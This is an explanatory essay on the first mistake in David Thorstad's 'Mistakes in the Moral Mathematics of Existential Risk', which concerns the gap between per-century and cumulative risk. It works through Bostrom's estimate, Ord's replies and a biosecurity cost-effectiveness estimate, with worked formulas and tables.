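# Cumulative and per-period risk: the first mistake in Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"

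## Risk in one century and risk over the whole future

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some philosophers hold that lowering this risk even very slightly does more good than fighting disease or poverty, because extinction would prevent every life that might otherwise follow. Their argument belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now, or the most important. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), define the view more mildly, as roughly the idea that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time.

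David Thorstad, one of those three editors, also criticizes the argument. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a working paper later published in *Ethics*, he argues that leading estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. The first mistake he identifies concerns how these estimates treat risk over time.

Thorstad's main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. For comparison, Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one life from malaria. At that price, which wouldn't hold at such a large scale, saving 100 million people would cost $500 billion. So on Bostrom's figures,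 a project that achieved that reduction in risk would be a better use of money than bed nets at any cost below $500 billion.

### Bostrom's sum

Bostrom follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in supposing that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and he assumes that at least one billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes at least 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. One percentage point is 10^-2, so a millionth of a percentage point is 10^-8, and 10^-8 of 10^16 lives is 10^8 lives, or 100 million.

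This is the most conservative of his totals, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. When he includes computer-based minds, his lower bound is 10^52 lives of ordinary length. The multiplication has the same form whichever total is used.

The last step relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A rescue attempt with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives. This is an average, since the attempt saves nobody nine times in ten. Bostrom's 100 million is also an average, but a much more lopsided one, because the cut in risk has a one-in-100-million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe and almost certainly makes no difference.

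A risk can be reduced by an absolute amount or by a fraction of its starting level. An absolute reduction of 10 percentage points takes a 20% risk to 10%, while a relative reduction of a tenth takes it to 18%. Bostrom speaks of percentage points, and his calculation needs an absolute reduction because it multiplies by the change in probability. If he had meant a relative reduction of 10^-8 in a 20% risk, the absolute change would have been 2 × 10^-9, and the answer 20 million lives. Thorstad gives this distinction little weight. In Eevee and Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a blog version of the argument that the forum user Eevee reposted, he points out that the two readings differ by a factor of 1/r, where r is the starting risk. If r is 10% or more, that factor is at most ten.

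### What both sides grant

Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life of a given quality and length has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. On these assumptions, the value of preventing extinction includes the full value of every happy life that would follow.

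Many philosophers reject some part of this argument. Some accept neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself make the world better. On this view, most of the 10^16 lives no longer count towards the case for reducing risk. Others discount the wellbeing of future people, or deny that tiny probabilities of enormous gains should settle a decision. Thorstad sets these objections aside. He adopts a broadly totalist view, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, because he thinks this is the most charitable choice for people who favour reducing existential risk.

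Thorstad also has a tactical reason for questioning the arithmetic. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading longtermists, estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved. Saving a life with bed nets costs $5,000, more than 30,000 times as much. If an ethical objection made future lives count for a tenth as much, asteroid detection would still be more than 3,000 times as cost-effective. But if mistaken arithmetic has inflated the estimates, ethical objections have a much smaller gap to close.

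Thorstad's models also treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction. Bostrom's definition is wider and includes cases where humanity survives but stagnates forever. Thorstad considers only extinction partly because many of the estimates he examines are of extinction risk, partly because on many views the other catastrophes would leave little of value, and partly to keep the models simple. In his models, each century counts in full if humanity survives it, and nothing counts after a catastrophe, so the calculation depends entirely on how long humanity survives.

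### Period risk and cumulative risk

Bostrom does not specify what length of time the risk covers in his claim about the millionth of a percentage point. Earlier in the same paper, he reports that people who have examined the question typically put existential risk at 10–20% for this century. This is a period risk, the chance of existential catastrophe within one period (here a century), given survival up to its start. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one existential catastrophe over a span of many periods. In Bostrom's scenario, the span is a billion years, or ten million centuries.

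The formula that links the two comes from multiplying chances of survival. If every century carries the same risk r, humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and through N with probability (1 − r)^N. Cumulative risk is whatever remains:

$$\text{cumulative risk} = 1 - (1 - r)^N$$

At a risk of 10% per century, cumulative risk is 19% over two centuries, about 65% over ten and about 99.997% over a hundred. At 1% per century, it still reaches 63% over a hundred. A risk that sounds tolerable for one century can therefore make catastrophe almost certain over enough centuries.

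Thorstad argues that Bostrom's claim makes sense only as a claim about cumulative risk. Multiplying 10^-8 by the full 10^16 lives requires an extra 10^-8 chance that humanity survives the whole billion years and all those lives are lived. But people alive today mostly affect the risk in their own century or nearby ones. To value their efforts, we need to know how much reducing this century's risk lowers cumulative risk.

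### Converting one into the other

Suppose that someone lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount d, from r₁ to r₁ − d, and leaves the risk in every later century as it was. Let S be the chance that humanity, having survived this century, also survives all the later ones. Before the cut, humanity reaches the end of the span with probability (1 − r₁)S. After the cut, the probability is (1 − r₁ + d)S. The difference is

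$$d \times S$$

So lowering this century's risk by one percentage point lowers cumulative risk by S percentage points. The size of this effect depends only on the risk in later centuries, not on this century's starting risk, r₁, because averting a catastrophe now helps humanity reach the end only if nothing else destroys it first.

If existential risk is 10% in each of two centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Cutting the first century's risk to 9% brings the cumulative risk down to 1 − 0.91 × 0.9, or 18.1%. The cut of one percentage point in the first century lowers cumulative risk by 0.9 points, because humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the second century.

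Now suppose the future lasts 100 centuries, each with a 10% risk. Humanity has to survive 99 more centuries after this one, and the chance of that is 0.9^99, or about 0.00003. The same one-point cut therefore raises humanity's chance of reaching the end by about 0.00003 of a percentage point, from about 0.00266% to about 0.00269%.

One can also start with a target for the whole span and calculate the cut in near-term risk needed to meet it. Dan Keys, commenting on Eevee and Thorstad's post, imagined someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Suppose that present actions can change only the first chance. Adding 10^-8 to the chance of lasting a billion years then requires adding 10^-4 to the chance of surviving the next thousand, which raises it from 1% to 1.01%. The near-term change is ten thousand times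 larger than the long-term one, but still only a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Counting lives along the way

S measures only the chance that humanity reaches the end of the span, but lives lived before then count too. Cutting this century's risk by d raises the chance that humanity survives the century and has a further future, long or short, by d. The value of the cut is therefore d × L, where L is the expected number of lives from this century on if humanity survives this century.

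In the two-century example, L is one full century of lives plus a 90% chance of another, or 1.9 centuries of lives. Bostrom's scenario has one billion lives per century, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth 1% of 1.9 billion, or 19 million lives. Over 100 centuries at 10% risk each, L is almost exactly ten centuries, and the same cut is worth 100 million lives. If humanity were sure to survive every later century, L would be 100 centuries and the cut would be worth one billion lives.

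Later risk therefore removes nine tenths of the value over this span, counted in lives. This loss is heavy, but much smaller than the factor of 0.00003 suggests, because most of the expected lives fall in the first few dozen centuries, which humanity has some real chance of seeing. The gap between L and the total that Bostrom multiplies by widens over longer spans, because the total grows with every century added while L, at 10% risk per century, stays at ten centuries.

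The table gives both measures for a span of 100 centuries, at several levels of later risk.

| Risk in each later century | Points off cumulative risk per point cut now | Centuries expected if humanity survives this one | Lives gained per point cut now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.00003 | 10 | 100 million |
| 1% | 0.37 | 63 | 634 million |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 95 | 952 million |
| 0% | 1 | 100 | 1 billion |

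In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out the value of cutting risk when risk is constant and the future has no end date. If each century has value v and carries risk r, then L is v/r, and cutting this century's risk by an absolute amount d is worth dv/r. A relative cut of a fraction f removes f × r of absolute risk, so the r cancels and the cut is worth fv. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely (f = 1) is therefore worth no more than one century of human life. Harris explains in a *Summary* of that paper why the level of risk makes no difference. If risk is high, the future that a cut protects is probably short, and if risk is low, halving it removes only a small amount.

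Thorstad credits this constant-risk model to Toby Ord, a longtermist, so the algebra did not originate with critics of longtermism. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), Ord had already found that the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming on a simple and natural model, and he asked what further assumptions would make it vast.

Some longtermist estimates build in a chance of survival from the start. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill allow only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. At ten billion lives per century, the full billion years would hold 10^17 lives, so they expect at least 10^14. An absolute cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk would then be worth at least a million lives. (Strictly, L is a little larger than 10^14, because it takes survival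 of this century as given. With a 20% risk this century it would be 1.25 × 10^14.)

Both d × S and d × L allow risk to vary from century to century. S is the product of each later century's chance of survival. If this century were followed by two more at 10% risk and then by 97 with no risk, S would be 0.81, compared with 0.00003 if all 99 later centuries carried 10% risk. This is why the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, matters so much to the argument. Thorstad's charge that Bostrom's tiny reduction is really an enormous one also depends on S. He and the longtermists disagree about the size of the conversion factor.

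## Thorstad's case that the small reduction is not small

Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim "not strictly speaking false" but misleading, and the blog version from Eevee and Thorstad more harshly calls it "rather worse than false". If someone did add 10^-8 to humanity's chance of lasting a billion years, with 10^16 lives at stake, the expected gain would be 100 million lives. But Thorstad argues that the cut in risk is far larger than it sounds, and that people alive today have little control over the centuries in which most of it would have to happen.

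The argument went through several versions. Thorstad put it on his blog in May 2023, and the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford, issued Thorstad's working paper that July. *Ethics* published the article in 2024, with "Three" dropped from the title. The conclusion hardened on the way. The submitted draft said that, under many assumptions, correcting the mistakes leaves the value of reducing existential risk "far from astronomical". In a later forum comment, Thorstad recalled that a referee found this too weak. He changed the introduction to say that, under many assumptions, projects aimed at the near term do more good than projects aimed at the long term, even within models that leading effective altruists have proposed. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have.)

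### One in a million per century

In the constant-risk model, where every century carries the same risk r, humanity survives Bostrom's ten million centuries with probability (1 − r)^10,000,000. Lowering cumulative risk by 10^-8 must leave a survival chance of at least 10^-8, whatever the chance was before. So Thorstad works out how low r has to be for humanity to have even that chance:

$$(1 - r)^{10{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-8}$$

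Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 10,000,000 × ln(1 − r) = −18.42. When r is very small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

$$r \approx \frac{18.42}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is a little under two in a million per century. The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, which is the answer for a survival chance of 10^-7. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because the threshold changes little with the target survival chance. Raising the target a millionfold, from 10^-8 to 1%, only lowers the threshold to about 4.6 × 10^-7, a quarter of its former level.

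Longtermists' own estimates of present risk are far above this threshold. Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median of 19%. Reducing a risk of 15–20% to the threshold means dividing it by roughly 100,000 in every century. At a constant 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting the billion years is a decimal point followed by about 969,000 zeros. Even at 0.1% per century, the decimal point is followed by more than 4,000 zeros.

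Dan Keys, commenting on the blog version, thought that humanity already had a better than 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, and wondered whether the target had therefore already been met. Thorstad answered that Bostrom meant an increase of 10^-8 over the current chance, which would also be hard to achieve. Thorstad had left out that calculation partly because the math was slightly harder, and partly because most academic readers would already find a risk of one in a million per century fairly implausible.

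How hard it would be to add the further 10^-8 depends on the starting risk. Suppose the chance of survival is already 1%, which corresponds to a constant risk of 4.6 × 10^-7 per century. Reducing that risk by about one part in five million would add the extra 10^-8, so the 100,000-fold drop is needed only if the constant risk starts high. But the reduction would have to last for ten million centuries. Eliminating only this century's risk would add less than half of the 10^-8.

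Keys also asked whether the one-in-a-million figure was some kind of average. Thorstad replied that one can roughly think of it that way, but that the average is a good guide only if risk varies little between centuries. He added that if much of the danger comes early, using an average makes the future look too valuable.

The arithmetic supports him on that last point. Eighty-two centuries at 20% risk per century, followed by perfect safety, also give a survival chance of about 10^-8. If humanity survived the first of those centuries, it could expect to last only about five centuries in total, compared with more than 500,000 at a steady risk of 1.8 × 10^-6 per century.

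On the same figures, the threshold overstates how far risk must fall to add Bostrom's 100 million expected lives. The 100,000-fold drop is needed for a 10^-8 chance of surviving the full billion years. A future with a constant risk of 1.8 × 10^-6 per century contains about 5 × 10^14 expected lives, far more than 100 million. Starting from 20% in every century, a cut to about 19.6% would add 100 million expected lives, nearly all of them in the next few dozen centuries, though even this cut would have to hold in every century.

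### What people today can change

Second, people can lower the risk in their own century and perhaps in nearby ones, but Thorstad doubts that anything they do now could lower the risk a thousand or a million centuries away by many orders of magnitude. An estimate stated in terms of cumulative risk therefore draws attention to something the present generation mostly can't control.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that people might found institutions that keep risk low for several centuries. On the constant-risk model this helps only modestly, since removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N centuries of human life. With Bostrom's population of one billion, five perfectly safe centuries would be worth five billion lives, which is only half a millionth of the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's total.

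Thorstad then grants, for the sake of argument, an action that cuts risk by the same fraction in every century forever. At a starting risk of 20%, cutting every century's risk by a tenth is worth five ninths of one century of human life, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. Both figures are small beside ten million centuries, because the remaining risk still ends the future fairly soon. (Eliminating risk in all centuries would have infinite value on this model, which has no end date, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.)

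Thorstad appeals to plausibility to support his claim about distant centuries. He asks whether institutions founded today to fight risk will really still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now. Either is hard to imagine, but he does not estimate how quickly the influence of present actions fades.

### The price of the cut in this century alone

Suppose, then, that people can lower this century's risk and no other. The constant-risk formula then gives the price of Bostrom's 10^-8. The v/r in it is the future that humanity can expect if it survives this century: one century's value v for certain, a (1 − r) chance of another v in the next century, and so on:

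$$L = v + (1 - r)v + (1 - r)^2 v + \dots = \frac{v}{r}$$

The sum has infinitely many terms, but if the risk per century is at least one in a million, stopping after ten million centuries changes the result by less than 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by an absolute amount d is worth d × v/r. In Bostrom's scenario, v is 10^9 lives and d is 10^-8, so the cut is worth 10/r lives.

The table is calculated from Thorstad's formula and Bostrom's population figure. Its last column shows the most a project could cost and still save lives as cheaply as bed nets do, at $5,000 per life.

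| Risk in each century | Lives gained by a cut of 10^-8 this century | Bostrom's figure is larger by a factor of | Break-even cost against bed nets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50 | 2 million | $250,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | $5 million |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | $50 million |
| One in a million | 10 million | 10 | $50 billion |
| None after this century | 100 million | 1 | $500 billion |

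If the risk that many longtermists see in this century persisted in later centuries, a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 50 lives. That value depends only on the risk in later centuries, so the fourth row, not the first, applies to someone who puts risk at 20% this century and one in a million in every later century.

Thorstad also calculates how many lives Bostrom's scenario contains if each century carries some risk. The total falls from 10^16 to about 10^12 at a risk of 0.1% per century, 10^11 at 1% and 4 billion at 20%. The last figure equals four centuries of lives, rather than the five given by v/r, because the calculation also includes the chance that humanity does not survive the present century.

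Setting d × 10^9 / r equal to Bostrom's 100 million lives gives d = r/10. So at any constant risk of one in a million or more, gaining that many lives by reducing only this century's risk requires cutting it by a tenth. If the risk is 20%, it has to fall to 18%, a cut two million times as large as a millionth of a percentage point.

This calculation supports Thorstad's case better than the 100,000-fold drop does, because it concerns the same 100 million lives that Bostrom counts and a risk that people today can affect. Reducing risk still has considerable value under it, since a project that cut this century's risk from 20% to 18% would do more good per dollar than bed nets if it cost less than $500 billion. But the project would have to visibly improve humanity's prospects this century, which is much harder to promise than a change of 10^-8.

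### Keeping risk low across generations

Thorstad concludes that the largest gains depend on people who haven't been born yet. Achieving those gains requires humanity to lower risk and keep it low, so each generation has to rely on later ones to do their part. In his example, the target risk is one in a million per century, but the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. To bring the average back to the target, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all, or a larger number would have to stay below it by a smaller margin.

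The second option is less daunting than the first. Offsetting one century at 10% risk over Bostrom's ten million centuries would require lowering the risk in each of the others from one in a million to 0.99 in a million. Most of the difficulty lies in getting the risk down to one in a million and keeping it there.

Thorstad sees four obstacles to achieving such low levels of risk. Doing so may demand substantial sacrifices, if it is possible at all. Each generation would suffer only a tiny fraction of the loss from an existential catastrophe, since most of it falls on people who would have lived later, so each would need an unusual degree of concern for those people. That concern is hard to instil because people are often impatient and only moderately altruistic. And no generation can do much to monitor or punish later ones, so each is tempted to enjoy the benefits of risky behaviour and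 pass the danger on.

Ord rejects the charge that Bostrom made a mistake, but he agrees with Thorstad on this point. In a comment on Thorstad's paper, he called the discussion of coordination very good and wrote that many people, including those who campaign for action on existential risk, neglect how important it is to get risk down and then keep it down. He pointed to his proposal of a constitution for humanity, which would commit each generation to stay within a diminishing share of a finite risk budget.

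The budget comes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, a forum post on the book, he compares risk to a non-renewable resource that humanity must divide among all future generations. Even if risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. But if risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

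On that schedule, risk would drop below one in a million after 88 centuries and keep falling. Ord thinks this may be easier than it sounds, because some work done now lowers risk in many later periods. His examples include a better understanding of existential risk, greater patience and prudence, and institutions that investigate and manage threats. He also suggests that humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. If so, risk could keep falling even if later generations made no greater effort than earlier ones.

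Such a constitution would still have to bind people who had no say in writing it. Thorstad leaves open which ways of binding them would be ethically acceptable, and whether humanity can coordinate to that degree.

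## The reply that the original estimates contain no error

In comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord accepts that lasting a billion years would require a very low risk, averaging roughly one in a billion per year, and he doubts that Bostrom would disagree. That rate is one in ten million per century, which would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving the whole span. Ord disagrees with Thorstad about what has to cause the fall in risk. Thorstad calls it the drop "that Bostrom envisions", as though the project under evaluation had to produce it. Ord answers that Bostrom needs only some chance that risk will fall that far, for whatever reason.

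A surgeon who saves a ten-year-old may give the child seventy more years of life without doing anything about the illnesses and accidents the child will face later. The operation is worth less if those dangers are severe, but the surgeon doesn't have to remove them. Likewise, the value of preventing extinction this century is d × L, and L already includes whatever chance humanity has of a long and safe future. On Ord's reading, Bostrom and Thorstad make different assumptions about L, and neither has made a mistake.

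Ord therefore also objects to the word "mistakes". He takes Thorstad's title to allude to Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which criticized ways of adding up benefits in common-sense morality. One was the idea that each member of a group is responsible for an equal share of the good that the group does. Thorstad does not object to how longtermists add up benefits, because he accepts their sum of expected wellbeing over all future people. He disagrees with them about how risk and population will change over time, and Ord thinks Thorstad's assumptions are more misleading than theirs.

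### What is left of the threshold

Dan Keys's two-stage example, from the comments on Eevee and Thorstad's post, supports Ord. In it, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the full billion, which gives one chance in a million overall. A constant risk of about 1.4 in a million per century would give the same chance, and that is already below Thorstad's threshold of 1.8 in a million. Yet someone with these beliefs is very gloomy about the near future, since a 1% chance of surviving ten centuries means a risk of about 37% in each.

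If people could change only this century's risk, Keys's gain of 0.01 percentage points over the first thousand years would require cutting that risk from about 36.9% to 36.3%. This cut is far easier than dividing the risk by 100,000, but it is still about 600,000 times larger than a cut of 10^-8.

The required cut is even smaller if the goal is to add Bostrom's 100 million expected lives, whenever they are lived, rather than to raise the chance of reaching the end. If the risk in Keys's second stage is constant at a little under one in a million per century, humanity could expect about a million more centuries once it got through the first ten. A cut of 0.0006 percentage points this century would then be enough to add 100 million expected lives.

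Thorstad answers that Bostrom meant a further reduction of 10^-8 from the current level of risk, but this doesn't restore the 100,000-fold drop. He conceded that this was a "more general and interesting" way to do the math, but it makes the required fall much smaller. If we start from Keys's one-in-a-million chance of survival, a constant risk would have to fall by only about one part in 1,400, though in every century.

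Thorstad warned that using a constant risk as a rough average overvalues the future if most of the danger comes early. If the level of risk is uncertain, using the average undervalues the future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, objects that a constant rate is appropriate only if we are sure that the yearly risk is fixed. It cites the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that figure is at least ten times too high.

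At a risk of 0.1% per year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, while at 0.01% it has a 37% chance. If both rates are equally credible, the chance of survival is about 18%. Using the average of the two rates, 0.055%, gives only 0.4%. So when nobody knows whether the risk is high or low, a single average can badly understate humanity's prospects, and the low-risk futures it neglects contain most of the expected lives.

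Ord suggests that Bostrom's estimate works if there is at least a small chance, say one in a million, that risk falls to about one in a billion per year. That would meet Thorstad's threshold, since humanity's chance of lasting a billion years would be roughly thirty times the required 10^-8. But it would not make a cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk worth 100 million lives. Suppose that later risk stays at 20% per century, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it falls to Ord's level as soon as this century ends. The cut is then worth about 113 lives, compared with 50 if risk were certain to stay at 20%.

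Ord says his best guess is much higher than one in a million, and the value rises almost in proportion to that probability. Joe Benton, another commenter on Eevee and Thorstad's post, gave at least a 5% chance to a future in which humanity faces a 10% risk per century for ten centuries and one in a million per century after that. If every other future is worth nothing, cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is worth about 190,000 lives. That is about 500 times less than Bostrom's figure, but nearly 4,000 times more than the 50 lives it is worth if risk stays at 20% per century.

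The threshold argument therefore still shows that humanity can last a billion years only if risk becomes extremely low and stays there, as Ord grants, but it doesn't show that a project must make risk that low and keep it there to do as much good as saving 100 million lives. Thorstad's complaint about Bostrom's wording is stronger. For a cut in this century's risk, the figure of 100 million is right only if later risk is close to zero, and Bostrom's sentence doesn't mention this condition.

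### A biosecurity estimate

Thorstad makes the same charge against an estimate for a specific project. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimal international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons by only 1%, a relative reduction, because anyone building such a weapon would probably design it to defeat medical defences. They put the cost at about $250 billion and calculated the price of saving one year of life:

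$$\text{cost per life-year} = \frac{C}{N \times L \times R}$$

C is the cost, N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in a century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the fraction by which the project reduces the risk. To estimate L, they assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the result to 10^16 life-years.

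They estimated N in three ways. Their Model 3 extrapolates from past terrorism and war, in which events become rarer by a fixed factor with each tenfold rise in the death toll. On this pattern, about one in 70,000 terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons would kill more than five billion people. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gave a risk of 1.4 × 10^-4 per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave 5 × 10^-5. For these two risks, the formula gives costs of $18 and $50 per life-year, respectively.

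(Model 3 is the easiest to follow through Thorstad's revisions. His tables print the lower bound for Model 1, which is based on a survey, as 0.005, while the 2017 paper has 0.0005, and only the second number reproduces the cost of $5.)

Thorstad's objection is that the estimate leaves out background risk, meaning existential risk from sources that a given intervention doesn't touch. Better hospitals might stop a plague, but they wouldn't stop an asteroid. He divides the total risk per century, r, into a biological part, b, and everything else, and keeps the other assumptions unchanged. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. If the project cuts biological risk by 1% in every century, it adds approximately

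$$10^{12} \times \frac{0.01\,b}{r^2}$$

life-years. If it cuts biological risk only in the present century, it adds

$$10^{12} \times \frac{0.01\,b}{r}$$

The second expression is the constant-risk formula dv/r again, with d = 0.01b. Dividing $250 billion by each result gives Thorstad's revised costs for Model 3.

| Total risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Revised, with a cut in every century | Revised, with a cut in this century only |
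| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 1% | $18–50 | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with a benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. If risk is cut in this century only, the cost per life-year in Model 3 is at least 18 times the benchmark, even at a total risk of 1%. At a total risk of 20%, it is at least 350 times the benchmark.

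At 1%, the middle column matches the original costs by coincidence, because dividing by r² means multiplying by 10,000, which is also the number of centuries in a million years. So a permanent 1% cut in a world with that much risk is worth the same as a single century's cut in a world that is perfectly safe afterwards.

### Which mistake the estimate makes

The row for 20%, read from left to right, suggests two separate errors. Adding background risk multiplies the cost by 400, and limiting the cut to this century multiplies it by another five. Thorstad presents limiting the cut to this century as a correction of the first mistake in his paper, cumulative risk, because he takes the 2017 estimate to value a 1% cut "across all time periods".

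But Millett and Snyder-Beattie define N as the number of biological threats expected in one century, and their $250 billion buys "1 century's worth of global protection", so their risk reduction covers only that century. The middle column is therefore an estimate for a much bigger project, which lowers biological risk in 10,000 successive centuries for the same $250 billion.

Without that column, the cost rises in a single step, and only L changes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would last a million years if it escaped a biological catastrophe. At a risk of 20% per century, it could expect only five centuries, or 2,000 times fewer life-years. At 1%, it could expect 100 centuries, or 100 times fewer. The whole increase in cost comes from this later risk. Thorstad's final figures are still correct on his assumptions, but he misdescribes how the original estimate went wrong.

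Millett and Snyder-Beattie stated their assumption about humanity's lifespan openly, so Ord's description of it as a different modelling choice fits better than "mistake". They also showed how much their estimate depended on it. For policymakers responsible mainly to people alive now and in the near future, they recalculated Model 3 with later costs and benefits discounted by 1% a year, and the cost rose to between $110,000 and $310,000 per life-year. A constant risk of extinction has much the same effect as a discount rate, because it makes each later year less likely to happen. A risk of 20% per century corresponds to a discount of about 0.2% per year, so Thorstad's revised costs fall between their two sets of results, as expected. But they offered the discounted figures as a concession to short-sighted governments, and never considered how other extinction risks would change their main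 estimate.

Ord says he cannot see how the second mistake differs much from the first. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also treats them together and answers both by giving some credence to a future with almost no risk of extinction. They are still different errors in principle, because the first is about how long a reduction in risk lasts and the second is about which dangers it covers.

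If engineered pandemics were the only threat to humanity, there would be no background risk. Someone who lowered the danger for one century and claimed credit for a million years of safety would make only the first mistake, by ignoring the pandemics of later centuries. Now suppose that total risk is 20% per century, of which biological risk makes up one percentage point, and that a project eliminates biological risk forever. The reduction lasts, but the other 19 points remain, so humanity's expected future grows only from 5 centuries to about 5.3. Someone who claimed credit for a million years in this case would make only the second mistake.

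Most real projects reduce one kind of risk for a limited time, and for these projects the two errors are largely the same. If humanity survives this century, a later catastrophe, biological or not, can still destroy it. Background risk has a separate effect only during the period in which the project reduces risk. If two independent threats each carried a 10% risk this century, eliminating one would raise the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of nine percentage points instead of ten. Thorstad's model excludes even that effect because he assumes, for simplicity, that biological and other catastrophes never occur in the same century.

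Ord was more intrigued by a complaint that Thorstad mentions only in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N and L separately and then multiply them, although a world with more biological catastrophes probably has a shorter future. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, N is 10^-4 and the future holds 10^13 life-years, and in the other, N is 10^-5 and the future holds 10^16. Multiplying the average N by the average L gives the project more than five times the value we get by multiplying each world's N by its own L and then averaging. This would be an error in the calculation itself, and Ord wished that Thorstad had developed the complaint.

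Ord defends the 2017 paper's assumption about the length of the future. He finds it reasonable to expect humanity to last about as long as a typical species, and adds that even a small chance of a much longer future can be enough to support the estimate. A 1-in-400 chance of lasting 500 million years, as the nautilus has, adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan. If humanity had that chance after surviving this century, Model 3's cost would fall to between $14 and $40 per life-year, even if every other possible future were short.

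Ord concedes that humanity won't reach the lifespan of a typical species if risk stays high, but he thinks persistent high risk is the more contentious assumption. Another commenter asked him why, and called this the main point of disagreement.

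## Whether risk will fall after this century, and how likely that must be

A cut in this century's risk loses little of its value if the danger lasts only a few centuries. If risk is 10% per century for three centuries, including this one, and then disappears, a cut of 0.01 percentage points now lowers cumulative risk by about 0.008 points. When a commenter put this example to Thorstad, he granted that the gap between period risk and cumulative risk is smaller in such cases. So two people who accept the same formulas can value the same project very differently if they expect different levels of risk in later centuries.

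The time of perils hypothesis goes back at least to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many planetary civilizations acquire the power to destroy themselves and that only some learn to limit its use. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad finds that the hypothesis can make risk reduction enormously valuable only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. He compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend to a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. Protection is worth a lot to the first person because a long life may follow, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and may do better to enjoy the time left.

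### How much credence is enough

Suppose that someone gives credence p to a future in which risk is close to zero in every century after this one, and otherwise expects 20% per century forever. For that person, Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk is worth about

$$p \times 100{,}000{,}000 + (1 - p) \times 50$$

lives. At p = 1%, that is a million lives, and at one in a million it is 150. The hopeful future and the bleak one contribute equally when p is about one in two million. Below that level the time of perils hypothesis hardly matters to the total, and above it the hypothesis supplies most of the value.

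The formula assumes that safety begins as soon as this century ends. The table shows the effect of safety beginning later, with risk staying at 20% per century until it does. Each extra century of danger reduces the safe future's expected value by a fifth.

| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Lives gained if safety is certain to follow | At 1% credence in safety | At one-in-a-million credence |
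| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 million | 1 million | 150 |
| 5 | 41 million | 410,000 | 91 |
| 10 | 13 million | 134,000 | 63 |
| 20 | 1.4 million | 14,000 | 51 |
| 50 | 1,800 | 68 | 50 |

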